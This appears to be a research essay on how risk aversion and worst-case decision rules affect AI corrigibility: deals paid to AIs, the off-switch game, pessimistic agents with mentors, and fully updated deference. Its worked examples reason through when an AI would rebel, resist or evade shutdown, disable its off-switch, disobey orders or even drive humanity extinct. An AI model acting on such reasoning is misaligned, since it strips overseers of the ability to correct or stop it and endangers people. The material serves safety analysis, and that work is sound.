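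Risk-averse AIs might also wait to rebel until they are likely to win, which would deprive people of warnings. A commenter named Ryan argued that failed takeover attempts by less cautious AIs would be much stronger evidence of danger than anything an AI revealed in a deal. Forethought answered a similar objection by saying that evidence of misalignment gained by paying AIs could serve as a warning without the damage. Thornley proposed giving an AI money to donate to a charity and watching whether the AI spends it on something else. Ryan still thought people would take a failed takeover far more seriously, but on balance he would prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones. He also worried that training might produce AIs so cautious that they never accept deals.

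A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why developers who could not stop an AI from wanting paperclips would be able to make it risk-averse about them. Forethought argues that risk aversion is easier to reward accurately and is compatible with many mistaken goals. It is still unclear whether caution learned on small gambles extends to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* has begun to test this.

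### Strict maximin in the same situation

A strict maximin agent can't use the comparison the proposal depends on, because it considers only the worst outcome of each option. Rebellion may leave it with $0, and so may cooperation, since the developers may not pay. The agent is therefore indifferent between a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of victory, and neither a 99% chance of payment nor a larger offer would change that.

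The worst-case agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it prefers the option with the lower chance of the worst outcome, it cooperates, since 49% is less than 50%. A CARA agent with a very high α behaves nearly the same way. If the worst-case agent instead continues to ignore probabilities and compares the next-worst outcomes, it rebels, because the universe is worth more than $394.

If developers could guarantee payment, a maximin agent would accept less than a CARA agent. One cent would be enough as long as the rebellion had any chance of failing, whereas the CARA agent would want $69 in the main example. But the guarantee would have to be absolute, as it would for retraining.

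Now suppose the developers will certainly replace the agent if it cooperates, and will pay it nothing. The worst outcome of either option is $0, so a worst-case rule ranks them equally. Rebellion also has a 50% chance of success, so any tie-break that considers the other outcomes or their probabilities favours it. Only a fixed default, such as always obeying when indifferent, would prevent rebellion. The CARA agent rebels too, because rebellion has an expected utility of almost 0.5 and cooperation has 0. Payments to an AI that faces replacement are meant to remove this incentive.

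Small changes to the outcomes can make the two rules select opposite actions. The chance of successful rebellion is 50% in every row of the next table.

| If the agent cooperates | If its rebellion fails | CARA, α = 0.01 | Strict maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% chance of $394, otherwise $0 | $0 | Cooperate | Indifferent |
| Certain replacement, $0 | $0 | Rebel | Indifferent |
| 99% chance of $394, otherwise $0 | A hidden backup worth $1 survives | Cooperate | Rebel |
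| Certain replacement, $0 | Overseers undo earlier work worth $1 | Rebel | Cooperate |

In the third row, the CARA agent compares expected utilities of about 0.97 and 0.50, so the backup hardly matters to it. The maximin agent rebels because $1 is better than the $0 it might receive for cooperating. In the last row, the threat of losing $1 stops the maximin agent but barely affects the CARA agent. Developers could therefore influence a CARA agent, but not a maximin agent, by making payment more reliable. A small penalty for failure could stop a maximin agent while having little effect on a CARA agent.

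The other worst-case rules can fail in different ways. A CVaR agent that averages the worst 20% of cases, measured in dollars, values both options in the main example at $0, so it is indifferent between them. If it averages the worst 60%, it values rebellion at a sixth of W and cooperation at only about $72, so it rebels. CVaR ignores outcomes above its cut-off but doesn't limit how much the outcomes below it can be worth.

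A maxmin agent with Forethought's utility function avoids that problem but may distrust the developers too much. Suppose it thinks the chance of payment is between 40% and 90%, and the chance of successful rebellion is between 45% and 55%. An ordinary CARA agent using the midpoints, 65% and 50%, would cooperate for about $147. The maxmin agent uses the lowest values, 40% and 45%, so it rebels if the prize is large enough, however much the developers offer. To be sure of its cooperation, developers would have to convince it that the chance of payment is above 45% even in the worst case.

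## When stopping is the cautious choice

In the rival argument, the worst outcomes are harms the agent causes, so it can avoid them by stopping. Suppose continuing a task yields 10 if all goes well and −100 if the agent causes an accident, while stopping yields 0. A maximin agent stops, even if the chance of an accident is one in a billion. An expected-utility maximiser stops only if that chance is above one in eleven. A CVaR agent stops if alpha is less than eleven times the chance of an accident.

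Stopping is the cautious choice here because of three conditions:

1. The harms that the agent might cause score below its own shutdown.
2. Stopping does no harm.
3. Harms that the agent merely fails to prevent do not count.

The maximin agent would continue if its objective assigned −200 to its own shutdown, to a crash that stopping might cause, or to a fire that it did not start but could put out.

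### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Designers can't list every harm in advance, so an agent needs some way to avoid harms that nobody has described to it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this by treating novelty as dangerous. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that designers already know to be safe. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent works as follows:

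1. It starts with a set of world models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.
2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β.
3. It values each policy at the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest value.
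4. Before acting, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's pessimistic value is zero.

The third step applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to a set of models that changes as the agent learns. The next table shows the rewards that three models predict for two actions.

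| Action | Model A, probability 70% | Model B, probability 26% | Model C, probability 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β at 95%, the agent keeps models A and B and takes the new action, which it values at 0.8. With β at 97%, it also keeps model C, so it values the new action at 0 and prefers the familiar one, although the new action has an expected reward of about 0.84. If the mentor would earn 0.7 in the world the agent has drawn, the agent defers when the random margin is below 0.2. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, this happens 10% of the time.

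### The guarantee and its price

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any point in its lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent gave to μ_E at the start. The mentor may still cause E.

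The proof depends on μ and μ_E making identical predictions until E happens, so if μ stays plausible until then, μ_E does too. As long as the agent keeps μ_E in its set, it assigns a value of zero to any policy that would immediately cause E. It therefore does something else, or calls the mentor if every policy has a value of zero. The agent could still go wrong if misleading evidence made both models look so improbable that it dropped μ_E, and the fraction in the formula limits the chance of this.

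Designers need a set of models that includes both the true environment and μ_E, but they don't need to define E or be able to recognise it. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the set includes both by admitting every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem covers events that a program can detect within related limits.

If w(μ_E) is one in a million, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires a level of pessimism, β, above 99.999999%. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because the agent could raise the probability of the true environment, and of μ_E along with it, before acting alone.

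The theorem applies to unprecedented events whether or not they are harmful, so the agent would avoid causing even the first cure for a disease. If nobody has ever disabled the agent's off-switch, doing so would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the switch alone. Cohen and Hutter add that causing an unprecedented event is probably never instrumentally useful to this agent, which removes the usual reason to resist shutdown. But the protection may end once the mentor has disabled the switch, for instance during maintenance.

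Despite the agent's caution, its policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. However, these results don't show how long the agent will depend on its mentor.

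The agent is also impractical to compute unless its set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter offer it as a guide for approximations but don't show that an approximation would keep the guarantee.

### Doubt about what the designer wants

An agent can also be pessimistic about its objective. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer wrote that function with certain training situations in mind. The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose a function if it produces behaviour they would like in those situations, and uses this to infer which rewards the designer may have intended.

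"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer called Alice, who trains a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. Alice forgets that lava exists. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't infer how Alice would want it to treat lava. It draws a sample of possible reward functions and chooses the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest.

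In the simple versions of the test, this robot reliably avoided lava, whereas a robot that took its reward literally might drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 measurements for each square. It still avoided lava, but it did worse when Alice defined the reward with a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

Whether such a robot stops when unsure depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose it is considering two reward functions that score two actions as follows.

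| Action | First reward function | Second reward function | Worst score | Worst score relative to left | Worst score relative to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The robot goes right if it uses the original scores, but if it uses relative scores, it chooses whichever action serves as the zero point. An agent that maximises the average and finds the two functions equally likely would be indifferent in all three cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the starting position is the zero point, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. If the zero point is its typical behaviour in training, it tries to repeat that behaviour. This second choice of zero point worked best in their preliminary tests.

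The robot's caution also keeps it away from good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask their designers follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on the method, still lists worst-case rewards and comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan.

### Measuring harm against inaction

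A designer can deliberately make inaction the zero point. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, study people who want to do good and dislike uncertainty about how much good they do. In the paper, the difference an action makes is how much better the outcome is than if the person had done nothing. Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to risk in that quantity, while axiological risk aversion is aversion to risk in the total value of the world.

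If an agent measures outcomes by the difference it makes, doing nothing always counts as zero, so the agent automatically satisfies the second and third conditions. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood, and the agent can open a gate that ruins some crops but greatly reduces the damage if the flood comes.

| Quantity | No flood | Flood | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value if the agent does nothing | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
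| Total value if it opens the gate | −10 | −100 | −100 |
| Difference made by opening the gate | −10 | 900 | −10 |

A maximin agent opens the gate if it judges options by total value, but does nothing if it judges them by the difference it makes, because opening the gate might make things slightly worse. An expected-value maximiser opens the gate on either measure, since subtracting the same baseline from both options doesn't change which has the higher average.

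Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines the value of each option.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is positive, B is better for the world, because both options have a 50% chance of 10 and B has a 50% chance of more than 20. But A always makes a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 20 + x. Someone averse to risk in the difference they make prefers A when x is small, and a maximin agent prefers A however large x is.

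Caution can lead to even worse results in groups. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they save four lives without the harm. Yet each prefers the safe project because their own risky project might save no one. Many copies of a cautious AI system could make the same mistake.

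These are strong objections if the goal is an agent that improves the world as much as possible. A designer who mainly wants an agent to accept shutdown might tolerate these drawbacks, because an agent that ignores the harms it fails to prevent has less reason to stay in control.

### When stopping does harm

The second condition fails for any system that people depend on from moment to moment. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane may cause a worse crash than the one it stopped to avoid. A surgical robot has a similar problem, and its safest option changes during the operation.

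| Stage | Worst result of continuing | Worst result of stopping | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | −100 | 0 | Stop |
| Patient open, nobody to take over | −100 | −500 | Continue |
| Patient open, surgeon ready to take over | −100 | −50 | Stop |

In the second row, the robot has a reason to resist a shutdown command even if its objective places no value on the robot's survival. This resistance is easier to remove than resistance that comes from treating shutdown as ruin, because overseers only need to provide a safe way to stop, such as letting a car pull over or keeping a surgeon on standby.

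Measuring harm against inaction doesn't solve this problem, because the designer has to decide when the inaction begins. If the robot compares its options with doing nothing from this moment on, abandoning a patient mid-operation counts as no harm. If it compares them with never having started the operation, abandoning the patient counts as a serious harm, and the robot again has a reason to continue. Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument, but they note that if the idea isn't coherent, preferences that rely on it have no basis.

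### When every act might end in catastrophe

A maximin agent that considers catastrophe possible after any act, but not after stopping, never acts. It is unlikely to resist shutdown, since tampering with the switch might also end in catastrophe. If it considers catastrophe possible after stopping as well, all its options tie, and its response to a shutdown command depends on how it breaks the tie.

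Cohen and Hutter avoid paralysis in two ways. Their agent ignores models outside its set, so it doesn't respond to every conceivable catastrophe. It also calls the mentor when all its options have a pessimistic value of zero. They prove that this happens only a finite number of times if the agent's actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

Extreme caution can defeat its own purpose when an agent has no mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that learning to maximise the worst possible return did more harm than good. The CVaR agent at the start of this section avoids paralysis if its alpha is large enough, but it then accepts some chance of causing an accident.

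### When the agent counts every harm

An agent whose objective counts all suffering, whoever causes it, does not meet the third condition. Forethought considers an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. The AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly improve welfare greatly but would slightly raise the risk of a hellish future, even if people judge the risk well worth taking. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out fates it considers worse. An AI that values only safety research could also disobey an instruction if it thought that following it would make the destruction of all such research more likely.

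The payments described in the previous section reduce this problem, because an AI that obeys can use its earnings to soften a catastrophe. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the AI disobeys, and suppose that obeying multiplies this risk by k. Let s be the chance that the AI receives its payment and can use it in a world where the catastrophe happens. If the payment is large enough to offset most of the harm, and the AI gets nothing for disobeying, it obeys roughly when

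k × r × (1 − s) < r, or k < 1 / (1 − s).

Forethought's figures follow from this. The AI will accept a doubling of the risk if s is above 50%, a tenfold increase if s is above 90%, and a thousandfold increase only if s is above 99.9%. Only the ratio of the new risk to the old one matters, so the problem is worst when the original risk is tiny. An instruction that raises the risk from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies it by 1,000, even though a catastrophe remains very unlikely.

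Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare. Rules, laws and instructions should limit any interest the AI has in welfare. If the AI ranks its own serious disobedience as the worst outcome, following instructions is the best way to avoid that outcome. Such an AI might even prefer shutdown, since it can't disobey once it is switched off.

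The idea that concern about suffering could justify extinction is older than this debate. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for as little avoidable suffering as possible instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Anyone who lived out their life would certainly suffer somewhat, so Popper's principle would oblige the ruler to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and considered the conclusion wicked.

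Smart's ruler needs no worst-case rule, because some future suffering is certain. With such a rule, an agent that also values happiness could reach the same conclusion merely because something worse than extinction is possible. Smart also anticipated the objection that other principles, such as Popper's opposition to tyranny, would stop the ruler. That objection fails if tyranny is wrong only because it leads to misery in the long run, since killing everyone leaves no long run. Similarly, limits will not restrain an AI that values them only as a means of reducing suffering.

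An agent that counts every harm has a reason to resist shutdown, because there might be no one to guard against those harms once it is gone. For example, its overseers could switch it off while it is preventing a disaster worse than extinction.

| Option | Worst outcome, counting all harm | Worst outcome, counting only harm the agent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | −100, an accident | −100 |
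| Accept shutdown | −10,000, the disaster | 0 |
| Cause extinction | −1,000 | −1,000 |

A maximin agent accepts shutdown if it counts only the harm it causes, but resists if it counts all harm. If there is any chance that the disaster will happen while the agent is running, the worst outcome in the first row also falls to −10,000, and extinction becomes the agent's best option.

Other worst-case rules can strengthen this motive. Suppose the chance of the accident is 1% if the agent keeps running, and the chance of the disaster is 0.1% if it is switched off. Other outcomes score zero. An expected-utility maximiser would give up at most 9 to stay on. A CVaR agent with an alpha of 5% values running at −20 and shutdown at −200, so it would give up to 180. The increase is twentyfold, as in the earlier interruption case, although here the agent attaches no value to its own survival.

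Overseers can reduce an agent's motive to resist shutdown by having another system or a team of people take over its protective work before they switch it off. A strict maximin agent would need to be certain that the replacement could not fail. Other agents would need to believe the overseers' promise that somebody will prevent the disaster, and people are sometimes wrong about such things.

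## Deferring to humans when their wishes are uncertain

An agent that stops whenever it might do harm also gives up the good it could have done. It can avoid that loss by proposing an action and letting a human decide whether it should go ahead or switch off. This kind of deference, which the rival argument relies on as protection against causing harm, works only to the extent that the human judges correctly.

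### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible, and it moves first, with three options:

1. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and yields U.
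2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The human then lets it act, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A perfectly rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so deferring yields max(U, 0). For example, if U is either +40 or −60, deferring yields either +40 or 0.

| Value of the action to the human | Act | Switch off | Defer |
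|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| −60 | −60 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring does at least as well as the alternatives in both rows. A decision rule respects statewise dominance if it never ranks one option below another when the first does at least as well in every state. Expected utility, maximin, maxmin expected utility, CVaR and entropic risk all respect it, so an agent that follows any of these rules is willing to defer, whatever probabilities it assigns to the states.

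Under some of the rules, the agent only weakly prefers to defer. The worst result of deferring is 0, the same as switching off, so a strict maximin agent needs a tie-break that counts the possible +40. A CVaR agent has the same problem if the bad state makes up all of its worst cases. A maxmin agent strictly prefers to defer as long as every distribution in its set gives +40 some chance.

For an expected-utility maximiser, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much deferring gains over the better of the other two options:

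Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching off, and the second is the expected harm it would do by acting. If +40 has a 60% chance, both terms are 24. If the robot is certain of U, one term is zero, so it gains nothing by asking.

The result requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the robot treats a press of the switch as a random event, deferring is worth only a fixed share of the value of acting, so it is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off.

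### Human error and a pessimistic agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and allows the action with probability

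π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 20, this human wrongly rejects an action worth +40 about 12% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −60 about 5% of the time.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. Uncertainty about U favours deferring, provided that the human's answers track U. A strong opinion about the action, in either direction, counts against it.

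This robot still averages over its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest studying robots whose choices hold up against a whole class of human behaviour. The maxmin rule provides one way to do this. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance p of +40 is between 30% and 90%, and that the human's error rate e is between 0% and 30%, whichever value U has. The expected value of deferring is

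40 × p × (1 − e) − 60 × (1 − p) × e.

The expected value of deferring is lowest when p and e are both 30%, where it equals 8.4 − 12.6 = −4.2. The lowest expected value of acting is 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 60 = −30. Switching off yields 0, so the agent switches itself off.

Now suppose being off scores −50. This penalty might be a mistake in the agent's objective, or it might reflect real harm to people, as when a surgical robot stops in the middle of an operation. Deferring becomes less attractive because it ends in shutdown whenever the human rejects the action, rightly or wrongly.

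| Option | Lowest expected value if being off scores 0 | Lowest expected value if being off scores −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −30 | −30 |
| Defer | −4.2 | −33.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | −50 |

The agent now bypasses the human. It would still defer if it could be sure that the human errs less than about 21% of the time. The limit is nearly the same, about 22%, for an agent that values being off at 0, but if that agent can't rule out a higher error rate, it switches itself off instead of resisting.

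The score for being off also matters at intermediate values. With the error rate still capped at 30%, the agent switches itself off if that score is between 0 and −10, defers to the human if it is between −10 and about −44, and bypasses the human if it is lower. A mildly negative score can therefore make the agent defer when it would otherwise switch itself off. In this example, distrust of humans makes the agent resist only when its objective scores shutdown as very bad.

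A strict maximin agent behaves differently because any chance of human error makes −60 a possible result of deferring. If being off scores above −60, the agent switches itself off, even if the human is wrong only once in a million cases. If being off scores below −60, it acts without asking.

### Doubt about the human and doubt about the action

The maxmin agent is pessimistic about both the human's judgement and its own action, and these two kinds of pessimism have opposite effects on resistance. Another agent maximises ordinary expected utility using the midpoints of both ranges, a 60% chance of +40 and a 15% error rate. The next table compares this midpoint agent with agents that are pessimistic about one or both quantities and use the midpoint for any remaining quantity.

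| What the agent is pessimistic about | Score of being off below which it bypasses the human |
|---|---|
| Neither | −39 |
| The human's judgement | −21 |
| The value of the action | −53 |
| Both | −44 |

An agent that is pessimistic about the human is more likely to resist, because it expects deferring to go badly but still sees its action as equally likely to turn out well or badly. Pessimism about the action makes resistance less likely, since resisting means taking that action without a check. An agent with both doubts resists slightly less readily than an expected-utility maximiser. A designer who wants a cautious agent to defer should therefore make it at least as doubtful about its own plans as about its overseers.

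An agent can also resist shutdown without giving it a low score if it is confident enough in its action. Suppose the chance of +40 is between 80% and 90%, and being off scores 0. The lowest expected value of acting is then 20, compared with 18.8 for deferring to a human who may err 30% of the time, so the agent acts without asking.

### How little distrust it takes

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a confident agent may stop deferring to a human it distrusts only slightly. For example, Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking raises the expected value to 40.5 because it removes the 10% chance of a bad booking.

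Suppose instead that Alice's answer is misleading with probability e. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e,

so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that any chance of misleading answers, however small, can have this effect if Rob is confident enough in the booking.

Caution makes Rob more willing to ask in this example, because asking protects against bad bookings, which matter more to an agent that focuses on its worst cases. If Rob instead maximises CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, booking outright is worth 0, because those cases are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Asking is worth about 1.7 with a 2% error rate, and it remains the best option until the error rate reaches about 8%.

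Neth also gives a reason not to defer that applies especially to worst-case agents. The argument for asking resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off in expectation. But worst-case agents sometimes prefer not to receive free information, as the next section explains. Even an agent that tries to maximise expected utility may reject it if it suspects that it will not update its beliefs correctly.

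This objection seems to contradict the dominance argument, which says that worst-case agents are willing to defer. Neth points out that the resolution depends on what happens after Alice replies. If Rob carries out her answer automatically, deferring has a fixed result in every state. The dominance argument then applies as long as her answers are correct, so only misleading answers threaten deference. If Rob hears the answer and then makes his own choice, an aversion to information can also stop him from asking.

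In that second arrangement, asking is also a weaker safeguard. With an error rate of 2%, an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. An overseer who wants a working off-switch needs the agent to obey the answer as well as be willing to hear it.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to an unreliable Alice if Rob's initial beliefs are sensible. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and giving an agent sensible beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard. For a maxmin agent, designers would have to choose a whole set of beliefs. The agent could switch itself off too often if the set is wide, or confidently bypass people if the set is narrow and built around a mistaken belief.

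### Other beliefs and other kinds of error

The normal distribution and the smooth error curve in the original game are convenient assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both and found that five numbers determine the robot's choice:

- the probability p that U is at least 0;
- the average value g of U when it is at least 0;
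- the average value b of U when it is negative;
- the probability r₊ that the human decides correctly when U is at least 0;
- the probability r₋ that the human decides correctly when U is negative.

The expected value of acting is pg + (1 − p)b, and the expected value of deferring is

p × r₊ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × b.

The robot should defer instead of acting if the expected harm that the human would prevent, (1 − p) × r₋ × |b|, exceeds the expected benefit that the human would block, p × (1 − r₊) × g. An overseer who rejects too many proposals and one who approves too many therefore affect the robot's choice differently, even if their overall error rates are the same.

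This also makes the maxmin calculation easy. The value of deferring rises with each of the five numbers, so if they can vary independently within their ranges, the lowest value occurs when all five are at their minimum. The agent does not need a detailed model of human psychology. In the earlier example, with the chance of +40 at 30% and the error rate at 30%, the human prevents an expected harm of 29.4 and blocks an expected benefit of 3.6. Deferring is therefore 25.8 better than acting, but its value is −4.2, which is still worse than switching off.

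In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg's team represents a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise their own utility, and note that the robot in that model never learns what the human prefers. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's tastes and decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. The human has bounded rationality, which means their limited abilities sometimes lead them to make mistakes, for instance when two recipes taste almost the same.

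Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a human may choose wrongly at random, a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never defers. Uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it, because the human may still make too many mistakes. In 1,000 simulations, they gave robots 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that represented uncertainty sometimes did, and which of three methods they used made little difference.

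They also consider a human who cannot tell two recipes apart and so names both. Deferring then has two possible values, each including a small penalty for the imprecise answer. Suppose these values are 8 and 12, and using the new recipe without asking is worth 10. A robot that judges deferring by its lower value acts without asking, while one that uses the higher value defers. The cautious criterion works against deference here because the robot applies it only to the result of asking and still uses an average to value its own action, much like the agent in the earlier table that doubted only the human.

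### Learning from a human's orders

The original game has only one round, so the robot never learns more about the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from the same person. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then either obeys or does something it expects the person to like better.

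"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that obeying every order is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot can do better by disobeying some orders, and it disobeys more as it learns what the human wants. In the long run, it follows an order only if it would have taken the same action anyway. A less rational human ultimately gains more from the robot's independence, but the robot takes longer to learn that human's preferences.

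These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. When its owner orders it to take a slow, quiet route, the robot may treat the order as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

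The recommendation also applies to worst-case agents, although the model behind it does not include such agents. A maxmin agent can guard against violating a possible preference only if that preference is in the set it considers. If the set leaves out preferences about noise, a pessimistic delivery robot might focus on the risk of being late, which would give it another reason to reject the quiet route.

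Milli and colleagues also compare the optimal robot with a simpler one that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the preferences that make the human's past orders most probable. The simpler robot is at least as obedient to a first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences. Its choices do not depend on how rational it believes the human to be, within the error model they use, so pessimism about the human's rationality would not make it disobey. The same pessimism could change what the optimal robot does.

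If its model is right, the simpler robot should almost always follow the first order it receives. Designers can therefore check the model by making the robot obey for an initial period and counting how often it would otherwise have disobeyed. If this happens often, the model probably leaves something out, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, the robot did better than one without this check when its model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing.

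### Errors that pessimism cannot reach

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a single programming error can do. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. In Carey's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is slightly better than the safe one if θ is 0 and disastrous if θ is 1.

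There is also a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error therefore has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 50, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could ever gain from the game. A shutdown button does not help because the faulty reward function gives the robot no reason to obey it.

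Pessimism about θ would not help either. According to the faulty function, the risky action earns at least 2, so even a strict maximin agent would choose it over the safe action or shutdown. The agent would have to consider the possibility of a sign error. If the set of functions it considers also included the correct one, the worst result of the risky action would be −50, and the agent would choose the safe action. Carey argues that covering every such error would require an agent that is uncertain about everything that could matter, which is not practical to compute.

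Hard-coding the robot to obey the button makes the game worth 0.9 to the human, because the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. However, a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can, and the expected loss then returns. A shutdown button is most useful when other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on as few assumptions as possible. For example, it could require one small module to be correct instead of the agent's entire system of beliefs.

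### Deference after the agent has learned enough

Even an agent with a sound model may defer only temporarily. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI that considers three utility functions and believes its programmers know which one is right. If they move to shut it down, it infers that its current guess is wrong and that they will do better without it, which gives it a reason to defer. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown, study the programmers until it knows the right function, and then pursue that function itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

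In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. They acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

In the example with +40 and −60, suppose that being off scores 0, and that by disabling the switch the agent could gain enough time to cut its own error rate to 5%. An expected-utility maximiser that uses the midpoints would value disabling the switch at 21.6, compared with 16.8 for deferring. For the maxmin agent, the lowest expected value of disabling the switch is 9.3, compared with 0 for switching off and −4.2 for deferring. Without this option it would have switched itself off, but now it resists, although its objective has not changed. Its distrust of the human becomes dangerous once it can rely on its better-informed future self, which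 it trusts more.

Some uncertainty may remain however much the agent learns. An expected-utility maximiser then averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as though it had one fixed goal. If it cannot tell whether paperclips or staples are valuable, for example, it might fill half the universe with each. A maxmin agent instead judges each action by its lowest expected value across its set. If the chance of +40 could still be anywhere between 30% and 90%, the lowest expected value of acting remains −30, so the agent switches itself off if being off scores 0 and acts if being off scores −50. It does not return to deferring in either case, because it can learn nothing new from the human's answer.

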